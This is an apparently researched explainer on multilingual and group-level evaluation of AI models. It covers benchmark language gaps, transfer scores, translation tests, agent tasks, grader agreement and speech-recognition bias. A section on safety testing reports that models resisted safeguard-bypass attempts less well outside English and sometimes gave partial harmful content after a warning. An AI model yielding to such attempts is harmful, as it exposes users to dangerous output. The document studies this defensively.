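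| GPT-OSS-120B | OpenAI | 78.9% | 72.3% | 92% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | 64.2% | 59.4% | 93% |
| Qwen3-30B | Alibaba | 53.9% | 43.4% | 81% |

Opus 4.7 scored about two points higher than Gemini 3 Flash in English but more than five points lower in other languages. A buyer who chose between them by English score would have picked the worse model for most other languages.

An average over many languages can also hide a weak one. Interfaze's vendor page *Multilingual Q&A* lists results on MMMLU, another translation of MMLU, which covers 14 languages. Grok 4.3 averaged 89.7% but got 76.3% in its weakest language, and GPT-5.4 Mini averaged 75.3% with a low of 57.0%. Google reports 88.4% on MMMLU for the largest Gemma 4 model, but a Swahili-speaking clinic can learn little from that score alone. The best models' averages are also now too close to separate them well. In spring 2026, the top three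 models in Artificial Analysis' *Global-MMLU-Lite Benchmark*, all from Google, were within one point of each other at 92% to 93%.

The size of the gap also depends on the task. *MuBench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) translated twelve English tests into 61 languages. On average, GPT-4o scored 2.3 points lower than in English on MMLU, but 11.2 points lower when judging whether one sentence follows from another and 10.8 points lower when choosing a sensible continuation of a short description. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and also translated the questions, so these figures are a poor guide to the gaps of current models. The difference between tasks is still a reason for caution about MMLU results, because a triage assistant has to work out what a patient means, which is closer to judging sentences than to recalling facts for an exam.

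### Hardness Adjusted Transfer

Developers often cite a higher score in other languages, or a smaller gap, as evidence that a model has become better at transferring its abilities between languages. Bajpai and colleagues show that neither measure is reliable for this. They plotted each model's accuracy in the source language against its average accuracy in other languages, and on all three of their tests the points lay close to a straight line (R² above 0.94), the same pattern as accuracy on the line. A model that gets better at mathematics in English will usually get better at it in Thai, even if its handling of Thai hasn't changed. Swahili, Telugu and Bengali were partial exceptions on the mathematics test, probably because newer models had made particular progress in those languages.

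The gap can also mislead in the other direction, because it can differ between two models that transfer equally well. Suppose two models both keep 80% of their English accuracy in Swahili. One scores 20% in English and 16% in Swahili, a gap of 4 points. The other scores 60% in English and 48% in Swahili, a gap of 12 points.

Bajpai and colleagues propose the Hardness Adjusted Transfer (HAT) score to separate transfer from general ability. The calculation has four steps.

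1. Ask the model each question ten times in the source language, and call the share of right answers s.
2. Ask the same question ten times in each of the other languages, and call the average share of right answers t.
3. Fit a straight line through zero, t = m × s, to the results for all the questions. The slope that fits best is m = Σst / Σs².
4. Multiply m by 100 to get the HAT score. A score of 100 means that the model does equally well in the other languages on questions of every difficulty.

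The formal definition is 2 × ∫ E[t | s] ds, with s running from 0 to 1, which equals m when the line fits. An ordinary average gives the most weight to the difficulty level that is most common for that model, and more questions are easy for a better model. The integral weights every difficulty level equally, so an improvement in English alone doesn't raise the score.

Two sizes of Google's open Gemma 3 model, with 27 billion and 1 billion parameters, show the difference on the short version of MMLU-ProX.

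| | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| English accuracy | 16.9% | 45.8% |
| Average accuracy in other languages | 14.2% | 39.4% |
| Gap | 2.7 points | 6.4 points |
| HAT score | 58.4 | 77.2 |

The small model has the smaller gap mainly because it has so little English accuracy to lose, so the gap makes the larger model look worse at transfer. Guessing alone would give about 10% in any language. Subtracting those 10 points from every score leaves the small model with 6.9 points in English and 4.2 in other languages, so it keeps 61%. The larger model keeps 29.4 of 35.8 points, or 82%. This rough correction agrees with the HAT scores that the larger model transfers better.

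The HAT score has its own problem with very weak models, however. A model that guessed at random on every ten-option question would have no language gap, but its expected HAT score would be only about 53, because its lucky answers in English wouldn't recur in other languages. Gemma 3 1B's score of 58 isn't much higher, so part of the rise to 77 may come from the larger model guessing less. Computing the score also takes ten times as many model runs as a single pass through the test.

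HAT is more useful for checking claims of progress. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B answered 25.4% of the ECLeKTic questions correctly in other languages, against 18.0% for the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, but their HAT scores were 82 and 80, too close to show a difference. The larger model's higher accuracy came mostly from having learned more facts. The median HAT score rose from 91 to 98 in mathematics, from 73 to 88 on MMLU-ProX and from 65 to 75 on ECLeKTic between models with training data from before January 2025 and models with later data. Some of this rise could come from newer models having been trained on the test questions.

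A clinic choosing between two models should still compare their accuracy in Swahili, since its patients benefit equally whether that accuracy comes from better transfer or better general ability. Bajpai and colleagues also say that ordinary scores still suit comparisons between languages within one model. HAT is useful to the clinic's developer, who may want to know whether extra training on Swahili improved the assistant's Swahili specifically or its general ability.

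### Round-trip translation

A model can pass a translated exam without writing a good sentence in the language. *MT-AIME24*, for instance, consists of translated competition mathematics problems with numerical answers. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) argue in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* that such tests mostly measure mathematics and factual knowledge. They sorted one Qwen model's mistakes by hand and found that on INCLUDE, a set of exam questions from many countries, more than 96% of its mistakes in Bengali and Chinese came from wrong facts rather than misreading the question.

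They instead have the model translate an English passage into another language and back. A second model, the judge, compares the result with the original. Each passage starts with 100 points and loses 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, such as an invented statement. It passes if it keeps at least 80 points. Nobody has to write a reference translation, and the judge only has to compare two English texts.

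Skorobogat and colleagues compared three tests with ratings from LMArena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' answers. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.94 for round-trip translation, −0.09 for the mathematics test MT-AIME24 and −0.26 for INCLUDE. The comparison covered only three Chinese models, each with and without reasoning, for a total of six variants. A correlation of 0.94 means that the two rankings were identical except for one swapped pair of neighbours. Only 6 of the 720 possible orders agree that well, so chance is an unlikely explanation, although the variants are not independent, since each model appears twice. The two negative correlations are compatible with anything from a clear negative relationship to a moderate positive one. Better evidence against MT-AIME24 is that turning on reasoning raised scores on it by more than 20 points but did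 not raise users' ratings.

The comparison with users also covered only seven widely spoken languages, including French, Chinese and Russian, so it doesn't show that round-trip scores predict what Swahili speakers think of a model.

For their main results, the researchers made the task harder by translating each text through four languages and then back into English. The African chain used Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic, and the South American chain used Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani. The table shows the share of passages that passed.

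| Model | Average of three chains of well-resourced languages | African chain | South American chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 97.0% | 78.5% | 40.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B, no reasoning | 89.0% | 60.0% | 4.0% |
| GLM-5, with reasoning | 89.8% | 30.5% | 7.0% |
| Kimi K2, with reasoning | 84.0% | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 80.0% | 0.5% | 2.0% |

Models that score similarly in well-resourced languages score very differently in the African chain, so this test separates them much better than a translated exam does. But the chains exaggerate how badly a model handles any one language. If each of the five translations kept the meaning of 90% of passages, only 59% would still have it at the end. A model could also fail the African chain because of its Amharic alone, so Gemini's 78.5% is not a measure of its Swahili.

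The clinics could run a simple English–Swahili–English version on triage messages in an afternoon, without a Swahili speaker. They should include informal messages, because on average only 31% of informal passages passed in the study, compared with 53% of all passages. A bad result would be a good reason to drop a model, but a good result is weaker evidence because some errors cancel out. For example, a model that always used the wrong Swahili word for "stroke" and translated it back as "stroke" would pass.

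### Questions written locally

Translated questions keep the subject matter of the original. A perfect Swahili translation of an American medical exam still asks about American patients and hospitals. Some test makers also remove local differences on purpose. When a question's answer might depend on culture, Han and colleagues dropped it from all 61 languages so that every language kept the same questions. This makes scores comparable across languages, but the test can't show whether a model knows local customs.

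Other researchers start from local material. INCLUDE has 22,655 questions in 44 languages from exams used in different regions. OpenAI's IndQA (2025) has 2,278 questions about Indian culture and everyday life in 12 languages, written by experts from India. AfriMed-QA has about 15,000 questions from medical schools in 16 African countries, but the questions are in English, so they test knowledge of African medicine and not of African languages.

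*RegioZH* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much local usage can matter within what most developers count as a single language. It tested 11 models on 2,607 multiple-choice questions about local Chinese expressions, including slang, idioms, polite forms and phrases mixed with other languages. People from five regions wrote the questions.

| Region | Average of 11 models | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People |
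|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 60.9% | 77.6% | 81.9% | 83.4% |
| Mainland China | 58.1% | 81.0% | 78.8% | 85.6% |
| Malaysia | 54.2% | 71.9% | 73.6% | 78.1% |
| Hong Kong | 39.4% | 61.5% | 80.8% | 81.5% |
| Singapore | 31.5% | 57.7% | 42.7% | 79.5% |

The models scored an average of 29.4 points lower on the Singaporean questions than on the Taiwanese ones, while people scored only 3.9 points lower, so the Singaporean questions are not much harder in themselves. DeepSeek-V3.1 nearly matched people on Hong Kong's expressions, but on Singapore's it got barely half as many right as people did. None of the models is among the strongest available at the end of 2026, and newer ones may do better.

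Part of the problem may be that models have learned an expression but don't use that knowledge when they answer. When Zheng and colleagues prompted five of the models to answer as an expert, accuracy rose in 20 of 25 combinations of model and region, by almost four points on average for Singapore, Malaysia and Hong Kong. The scoring is also strict, because some questions have several right options and a model gets credit only if it selects all of them and nothing else.

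Swahili also varies by region, for example between Zanzibar, Nairobi and eastern Congo, and many speakers mix in English or French. A score for "Swahili" may be based on text unlike what the clinics' patients write.

Scores on local sets are hard to compare across languages because the questions differ as well as the language. Skorobogat and colleagues point out that INCLUDE may test German with questions for a driving licence and French with questions on other subjects. If a model scores 80% in German and 70% in French, the difference could come from the language, the subject or the difficulty of the exam. The way questions are selected also distorts comparisons. OpenAI kept only the IndQA questions that most of its own strongest models had failed, and it advises against using the results to rank languages. RegioZH includes human scores, which help account for differences in difficulty,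 but most local sets don't.

The clinics can separate the effect of language from that of content by testing both sets of messages in both languages. Translators put a sample of the English test messages into Swahili and a sample of the clinics' messages into English. The accuracies below are invented.

| | In English | In Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Messages from the English test | 90% | 84% |
| Messages from the clinics | 80% | 72% |

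Accuracy falls by 18 points between the original test and the clinics' real messages. Changing only the language lowers accuracy by 6 to 8 points, and changing only the messages lowers it by 10 to 12. A model with perfect Swahili would still get one in five of the clinics' messages wrong, so the developer should look first at what patients there write about, such as fevers in places where malaria is common. The translators have to keep the misspellings, slang and vague phrases of the original messages. If they tidy them up, the English versions become easier, and errors caused by messy writing will be counted in the table as errors caused by the language.

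## Testing whole tasks, safety behaviour and graders in each language

Most of the tests so far score one answer to one question. Suppose the triage developer extends the assistant to also look up the patient's record, book an appointment and write a reply in Swahili. If this takes 20 steps, and the assistant gets each step right 99% of the time in English and 98% in Swahili (invented figures), a test of single steps would show a gap of one percentage point. But the assistant would complete 82% of whole tasks in English and 67% in Swahili. These completion rates assume that errors are independent and that the assistant never repairs one. Real agents repair some of their mistakes, though a cancelled appointment or a message to the wrong patient may be hard to undo.

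### OmnilingualGAIA2

*OMNILINGUALGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) measured the language gap on tasks of this kind. The team, mostly at Meta, started from GAIA2, an English benchmark in which an agent uses apps such as email and a calendar on a simulated phone. One task is to save 13 apartments, work out their average price and email it to a broker. A program compares the agent's actions with a reference list, and a language model grades any free text.

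The team machine-translated the tasks and the contents of the apps into Spanish, Portuguese, French, Italian, German, Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi, Japanese and Mandarin. The tasks were of four kinds, with 160 of each: searching for information, carrying out instructions, adapting to changes and handling ambiguous requests. Each agent had three tries at every task, and a task counts as solved in the table if any try succeeded.

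| Agent | English | Average of ten other languages | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.7% | 73.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4% | 58.5% | 9.9 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 66.5% | 54.2% | 12.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 63.3% | 51.4% | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 53.4% | 8.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 62.2% | 50.2% | 12.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 56.6% | 38.2% | 18.4 |

Every agent did worse outside English, but their ranking barely changed. Newer models have since overtaken the best of these agents, and the gap between English and other languages may have narrowed. But none of the ten languages is low-resource, and the team expects larger gaps for low-resource languages.

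The size of the gap depends heavily on what counts as success. These are the results for Opus 4.7, averaged over the four kinds of task.

| Rule | English | Other languages | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of three tries succeeds | 82.7% | 73.6% | 9.1 |
| Average success on a single try | 71.3% | 57.3% | 14.0 |
| All three tries succeed | 57.4% | 39.9% | 17.5 |

Opus 4.7 can usually find a solution in another language, but less consistently than in English. The best-of-three figure is useful for a programmer who can run an agent several times and keep the best result. But a patient gets only one try, and a clinic that handles the same request every day needs every try to succeed. On a single try, Opus 4.7 kept 80% of its English score, compared with 93% on the translated exam MMLU-ProX.

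The rule also changes the comparison between agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7 have almost the same gap on the best of three tries, but on a single try Gemini's gap is 7.7 points and Opus's is 14.0. Opus is still the better choice because, outside English, it succeeded on all three tries about twice as often as Gemini.

Opus's failure rate was 17 percentage points higher in other languages than in English. Most of the increase came from taking too many or too few actions (10.6 points) and from unsatisfactory written replies (6.2 points). Almost none came from wrong numbers or wrong categories, such as the wrong set of guests for a meeting. Exams with multiple-choice or numerical answers don't test actions or written replies, which may be why exam scores look so similar across languages.

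Caciolai and colleagues also report that larger models don't close the gap. Among four Qwen3.5 models, it grew from 8.1 points for the smallest to 12.7 for the largest. As with the two Gemma 3 models, though, the gap in points is misleading, because the largest model kept a larger share of its English score in other languages (60%) than the smallest did (55%).

### Agent, translation or grader

A failure in another language may come from the agent, the translation or the grader. To separate these causes, the team examined tasks that Opus 4.7 had completed in English but failed in another language. A diagnostic AI agent compared each failed run with a successful English run and identified the cause. Five people reviewed 140 of its verdicts and agreed with 128 (91%).

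| Fault | Estimated share of the gap | Tasks that Opus never completed in the other language | Tasks that it completed on some tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 55% | 33% | 75% |
| Translation | 35% | 59% | 12% |
| Grader | 10% | 8% | 13% |

By these shares, about 8 points of the 14-point single-try gap come from the agent, 5 from the translation and 1 from the grader. A bad translation tends to make every try fail, while an agent's mistake usually makes only some fail, so bad translations probably account for a larger share of the best-of-three gap than of the single-try gap. The team didn't break down the other six agents' failures by cause, and the shares may differ for a weaker model.

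The translation faults were often subtle. One task asked for events "whose titles begin with 'Research'", but the Spanish, Mandarin and Japanese versions used a word for job titles, so the agent searched for people's jobs and found nothing. The grader also made errors, such as rejecting a Spanish message for misspelling the name "Dupont" when the agent had spelled it correctly.

Some failures are hard to classify. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete "my contact from the US", but the user has two American contacts. In English, the singular doesn't match the two contacts, and the agent asked which one to delete. Mandarin, Japanese and Indonesian don't have to mark the singular, and in those languages the agent deleted both. The team calls this a translation fault, but a native speaker could easily write the same sentence, and a careful assistant would still check before deleting two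 contacts. In other cases, the team may be too harsh on the agent. The checking program fails an agent that makes a mistake and then corrects it, because the number of actions no longer matches the reference. The team records this as an agent error even though the final result is right. The 55% is a reasonable estimate for one model, but it depends on how the team classified cases like these.

### The quality of generated text

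A reply can contain the right information and still be badly written. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) tested more than 50 models on grammar and translation in 30 languages. They work for RWS TrainAI, part of a language-services business that stands to gain from evidence that models still need linguists. They keep the test sentences private, which prevents developers from training on them but makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

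For the grammar test, linguists wrote 100 sentences per language, half of them with an error, and the model had to say whether each sentence was correct. One incorrect Fijian sentence, about eating a fish, uses the form of "eat" that takes no object. The score is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for guessing. The best model scored 0.36, judging about two thirds of the sentences correctly. Many models that translated well scored close to 0. They accepted incorrect sentences more often than they rejected correct ones.

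The linguists kept only sentences that at least two of five models had got wrong, so these scores don't show how often models miss ordinary mistakes. They do show that fluent output is weak evidence that a model can proofread, so a developer shouldn't rely on the assistant to check its own Swahili.

The second test is a round-trip translation like that of Skorobogat and colleagues. Burkert and colleagues used the same 100 English sentences for 29 languages, so these scores are comparable across languages. Translation quality correlated strongly with the logarithm of a language's share of web pages (0.86), though the gap for rare languages is smaller in newer models. Models mostly preserved numbers, dates and idioms, but they more often lost track of who did what when a passage involved two people of the same sex. This could matter when a mother writes about her son and his father in Swahili,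 whose pronouns don't distinguish "he" from "she". Swahili wasn't among the languages tested; the closest was Kinyarwanda, another Bantu language.

Answers can also differ between languages without being wrong. Baluta (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same 12 prompts in six European languages. The French answers were about 30% longer than the German ones. When a sentence didn't make clear whom it referred to, the model declined to choose in German but picked an interpretation in Spanish without mentioning the ambiguity. One assessor judged 216 answers, so this is only tentative evidence of a pattern, but the clinics could check whether their assistant asks for missing details as readily in Swahili as in English.

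### Refusals and harmful answers

Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and much of that training is in English. Government institutes from eight countries and the European Union tested whether the training also works in other languages. They announced the exercise in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), and Vij, Chua and colleagues report the full results in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026).

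The institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. People who knew each language then judged whether the answers were acceptable. On average, 85% of one model's answers and 74% of the other's were acceptable, and every language was within about 10 to 15% of English. The models were weakest at resisting attempts to bypass their safeguards, especially outside English.

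On privacy, English scored about 8 points below the safest language for one model and 14 points below for the other. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points within a category, so a clinic can't assume that one model's safety results in a language apply to another model. In several languages, including Swahili, a model sometimes began with a warning and then gave part of the harmful content. Meaningless or invented text was more common in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili.

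What counts as harmful also varies by place. The Canadian reviewers found that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's work no longer tested for copyright violations, because the copyright had expired in Canada. This is another example of concept shift, and translating the prompt can't fix it.

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a second exercise, which tested agents on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It covered nine languages, adding Hindi to eight of these languages and leaving out Cantonese and Malay. One agent passed 46% of tasks on average and the other 23%. English had a small advantage overall, but only one agent accounted for it. With 156 tasks per language and a single run, each result has a margin of error of up to eight percentage points, too wide to rank most of the languages. The low pass rates also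 overstate the danger, because an agent could fail a harmless task just because it couldn't use its tools. Some of those failures came from the translation, for example when a name appeared in one form in the task and another in the tool.

Newer models have replaced the ones used in both exercises, so the percentages are out of date. The methods are still useful, and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, gives similar advice. Its brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) recommends testing the model and the finished product separately. A product may add filters that block harmful requests in English but miss them in Swahili, and retraining the model wouldn't fix the filters.

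### Detectors and graders

Many products include a hallucination detector, a tool that estimates whether a model's answer is false. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) tested three detection methods on four open models. The most accurate method trains a small classifier on signals from inside the model as it answers. The table shows one such detector's average AUC on questions about capitals, by the language of its training data.

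| Language of the questions | Trained on English only | Trained on all five languages | Trained on that language |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Hindi | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Bengali | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Urdu | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

The detector trained on English had an AUC of about 0.80 in English, but it was little better than guessing in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Training it on data in those languages recovered most of the loss. A developer that moves its assistant to Swahili therefore needs labelled Swahili answers for the detector too. The researchers used about 2,000 labelled answers per language but didn't test whether fewer would be enough.

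Datta and colleagues emphasise a more hopeful result: detectors trained in the right language lose much less accuracy than the models they monitor. The comparison somewhat favours the detectors, because guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, while a model's accuracy on open questions can fall almost to zero. Even a detector that works equally well in two languages misses more errors in the language where the model makes more of them. The largest model named 86% of capitals correctly in English and about 37% in Bengali. If a detector caught 70% of the wrong answers in both languages, it would miss about 4 errors per 100 questions in English and 19 in Bengali.

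Automated graders have a similar problem. Caciolai and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which graders' agreement with people dropped sharply in low-resource languages. In the institutes' test of agents, one grader's verdicts differed from people's on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other's on 23% to 41%. The rates were highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. The graders were usually more lenient than people, but they were stricter in Mandarin.

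However, the amount of text available in a language doesn't reliably predict how often a grader will agree with people. In the institutes' earlier test of chat answers, the grader disagreed with people most often in Japanese (18.9% of answers), which has plenty of text available, and on no more than 5% of answers in Swahili. A common cause of disagreement was that the grader accepted an answer because it opened with a warning, even though harmful content followed. Good agreement on one task in Swahili therefore doesn't show that a grader will agree with people on another task.

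A grader can also be poor despite a high rate of agreement. Suppose a Swahili-speaking nurse and a grader mark the same 200 of the assistant's replies, and each accepts 180.

| | Nurse accepts | Nurse rejects | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts | 168 | 12 | 180 |
| Grader rejects | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| All | 180 | 20 | 200 |

They agree on 176 replies, or 88%, but the grader accepted 12 of the 20 replies that the nurse rejected. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

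κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two markers who each accept 90% of replies at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). With observed agreement of 88%, κ is therefore (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Caciolai and colleagues report much higher values for their grader, from 0.89 in Turkish to 0.97 in English and Mandarin. But people judged only the English runs, and the team reused those labels for the translations. The values therefore show that translation rarely changed the grader's verdict, but not whether a Turkish speaker would agree with it.

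### Finding the cause before blaming the model

The clinics can combine these checks in one procedure.

1. Swahili speakers, including at least one clinician, try to complete each translated task from the Swahili version alone. If they can't, the clinics correct the task. They also check that names and terms match across the message, the patient's record and the tools.
2. Swahili speakers mark a sample of replies without seeing the grader's verdicts, and English speakers do the same in English. The sample includes replies that the grader accepted. For each language, the clinics calculate kappa and the share of bad replies that the grader let through.
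3. The assistant attempts every task several times in both languages, and the clinics report the success rate on one try and on all tries.
4. For each task with different results in the two languages, a reviewer reads both runs and records whether the assistant, the translation or the grader was at fault.
5. The clinics correct the translations and the grader, then repeat the test in both languages.

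Suppose the assistant completes 160 of 200 tasks in English and 124 in Swahili, an 18-point gap. It completes 44 tasks only in English and 8 only in Swahili. Reviewers attribute 24 of the 44 Swahili failures to the assistant, 14 to the translation and 6 to the grader. If the assistant passes the other 20 tasks once the translations and grader are fixed, its Swahili total rises to 144 and the gap shrinks to 8 points.

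That figure is too favourable if the grader passes bad Swahili replies, because reviewers who read only failures never see those replies. If the reviewers also read the 124 accepted Swahili runs and rejected 10, but found no such errors in English, the Swahili total would be 134 and the gap would be 13 points. The attribution for Opus 4.7 has the same weakness, because the team examined only failed runs.

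The clinics should disregard a failure caused by mistranslation only if the testers introduced the mistranslation. Some products translate a patient's message into English before the model reads it, then translate the reply back. The clinics should count mistranslations by these products as product failures, because patients will encounter them too.

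## Testing across groups of users

Even after correcting the translations and the grader, the clinics have only one score for all their Swahili-speaking patients. The assistant can score well overall and still work badly for some of them. Suppose it catches 90% of urgent messages, and patients aged 60 or over send a tenth of those messages. It could catch 92% of urgent messages from younger patients and only 72% from older ones (0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 72% = 90%). It would then miss older patients' urgent messages three and a half times as often as younger patients'. Disaggregated evaluation, which reports results separately for each group of cases or users, would reveal this gap.

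The gap could have several causes, and the remedy depends on which one applies.

- Few training cases: the developer had few messages from older patients, so the model learned less about how their illnesses appear. More examples would help.
- Worse input quality: older patients' phones record poor sound. Better microphones may help more than retraining.
- Different wording: older patients use words for symptoms that were rare in the training data.
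- Less accurate labels: doctors misjudge this group's messages more often, and the model learns their mistakes. If the test labels contain the same mistakes, the test won't reveal the problem.
- Different treatment of a recognised group: the model infers the writer's age and answers differently, even when the symptoms are the same.

### Speech recognition

For patients who dictate their messages, errors in speech recognition can become errors in triage. The standard measure is the word error rate,

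word error rate = (S + D + I) / N,

where S, D and I are the numbers of words the system replaced, dropped and added, and N is the number of words the person said. Every word counts equally. If a patient says "no chest pain today" and the system drops "no", the rate is 25%. It is also 25% if the patient says "my my chest hurts" and the system drops the repeated "my", which is harmless.

In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The rate exceeded 50% on 23% of the Black speakers' recordings and 1.6% of the white speakers'. The gap was equally large when both groups said identical phrases, so the researchers attributed it to how the systems process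 sound rather than to vocabulary or grammar.

Recording quality may explain part of the gap. Some of the interviews with Black speakers came from Princeville, North Carolina, where the interviewers used tape recorders. In Li, Cohen and Pakhomov's *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance* (2024), OpenAI's Whisper had a word error rate of 56% on the Princeville interviews but 29% on residents of the same town in a professionally recorded documentary. Comparing identical phrases doesn't rule out this explanation, because the recordings differ even when the words match. But recording quality may not account for the whole difference, because the documentary had only 316 utterances and its speakers may talk differently from those in the interviews.

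*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested four commercial speech recognition systems, as of 2022, on consistent recordings of people reading the same word lists. The average word error rate across the systems was 20% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers. The size of this gap is very uncertain because each group had only four speakers.

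Newer systems make fewer errors, but large gaps remain. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading the same set of sentences. Black speakers had the highest word error rate of any ethnic group with all nine models. With Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, the rate was 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers, a ratio of about three. With Whisper-large-v3, the rates were 10.2% and 9.4%, close enough that chance could explain the difference. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B is still more accurate for Black speakers, but a buyer who compared only the ratios would have chosen Whisper. Ginjala and colleagues therefore recommend reporting each group's error rate as well as the relative gap.

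A model with a better average can still do worse on one accent. On a separate set of recordings, Whisper-large-v3 made fewer errors overall than the much smaller Whisper-small, but more on Indian-accented English (19.0% against 17.6%), largely because it added words that nobody had said. Noise can also widen the gap between accents. Adding moderate background noise raised the ratio between Qwen's error rates on its worst and best accents from 1.8 to 3.0, so the clinics should also test with recordings made in noisy places.

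In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) examined whether accent gaps narrowed across 16 speech recognition systems released between 2021 and 2025. On each of eight datasets, they compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that had the worst average results. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points, and it narrowed significantly over time on only two datasets. On one dataset, the word error rate for English speakers with a Nkore accent, from Uganda, was 65 points higher with Meta's MMS than with an older Whisper model. Meta built MMS to cover more languages but had not tested it on any benchmark designed to represent several accents. Choosing the worst accent after seeing the results makes the gaps look larger, but the comparison still shows that switching to a newer system can greatly increase errors for one group.

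Testing specific features of a dialect can suggest what to fix. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, studied how two features of the dialect affected speech recognition in 10,036 utterances. Shortening a final group of consonants, as in "tes'" for "test", mostly affected the transcription of that word. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "she happy", raised the error rate of the whole utterance. Larger or better-trained versions of a model made fewer errors overall but did not consistently reduce the effect of either feature. Developers may therefore need training examples of these features, as well as more speech in general.

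Results by age are less consistent. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) cites studies in which systems were less accurate for older adults and for people with memory problems or dementia. In *Voice of India* (2026), speakers aged 18 to 22 had higher error rates than those aged 46 and over, but differences by age, sex and income were small compared with the effect of sound quality. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a word error rate of 13% on the clearest quarter of recordings and 23% on the least clear quarter. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) also found only small differences by age in one dataset, where speakers labelled Latino and Asian had the highest error rates.

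Transcription errors can also change decisions based on the transcripts. Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to assess how well tutors taught. Black tutors scored higher than white tutors when the classifiers used human transcripts, but this advantage disappeared when they used automatic transcripts. Fine-tuning the speech recogniser on Black speech reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. This is a reason for the clinics to measure missed urgent messages in each group as well as the word error rate.

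### Skin tone

The best-known early evidence on skin tone comes from *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that classified faces as male or female. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Those systems are long out of date, but the study showed that a single accuracy figure can hide large differences between groups.

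Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) tested AI models on photographs of skin conditions with diagnoses confirmed by biopsy. The models did worse on dark skin, and so did dermatologists who judged the same photographs. Dermatologists often label training images, so models can learn their errors. A test that used dermatologists' opinions as the right answers could have missed the models' weaker performance on dark skin. Fine-tuning on the new photographs closed the gap between light and dark skin, which suggests that the images contained enough information for the models to do equally well on both.

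### Fairness corrections at other hospitals

Developers can often close a gap between groups during training, but it may return when the model is used elsewhere. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston to detect three conditions or identify images free of abnormal findings. For each condition, they measured the gap between groups in the share of sick patients that a model missed. For enlarged hearts, ordinary models had a gap of about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100.

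Some of the training methods were designed to reduce such gaps, such as by reweighting cases by group or removing group information from the model's internal features. On other Boston images, several of these methods closed the gap with little loss in AUC. When the team tested the models on X-rays from other hospitals, models with a higher AUC in Boston usually had a higher AUC elsewhere, but those with small gaps in Boston did not reliably have small gaps elsewhere. Across 16 combinations of task and patient attribute, the correlation between the gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was negative in five and weakly positive in three. It ranged from −0.50 for collapsed lungs, with patients grouped by sex and race, to 0.98 for fluid around the lungs, with patients grouped by age.

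Yang and colleagues examined a model trained in California to recognise images without abnormal findings. In California, it was about equally likely to call sick men and sick women healthy. In Boston, that error rate was 0.8 percentage points higher for men and 3.9 points higher for women, which opened a gap of about three points. Correcting the model further in California would not have helped, because there was almost no gap there.

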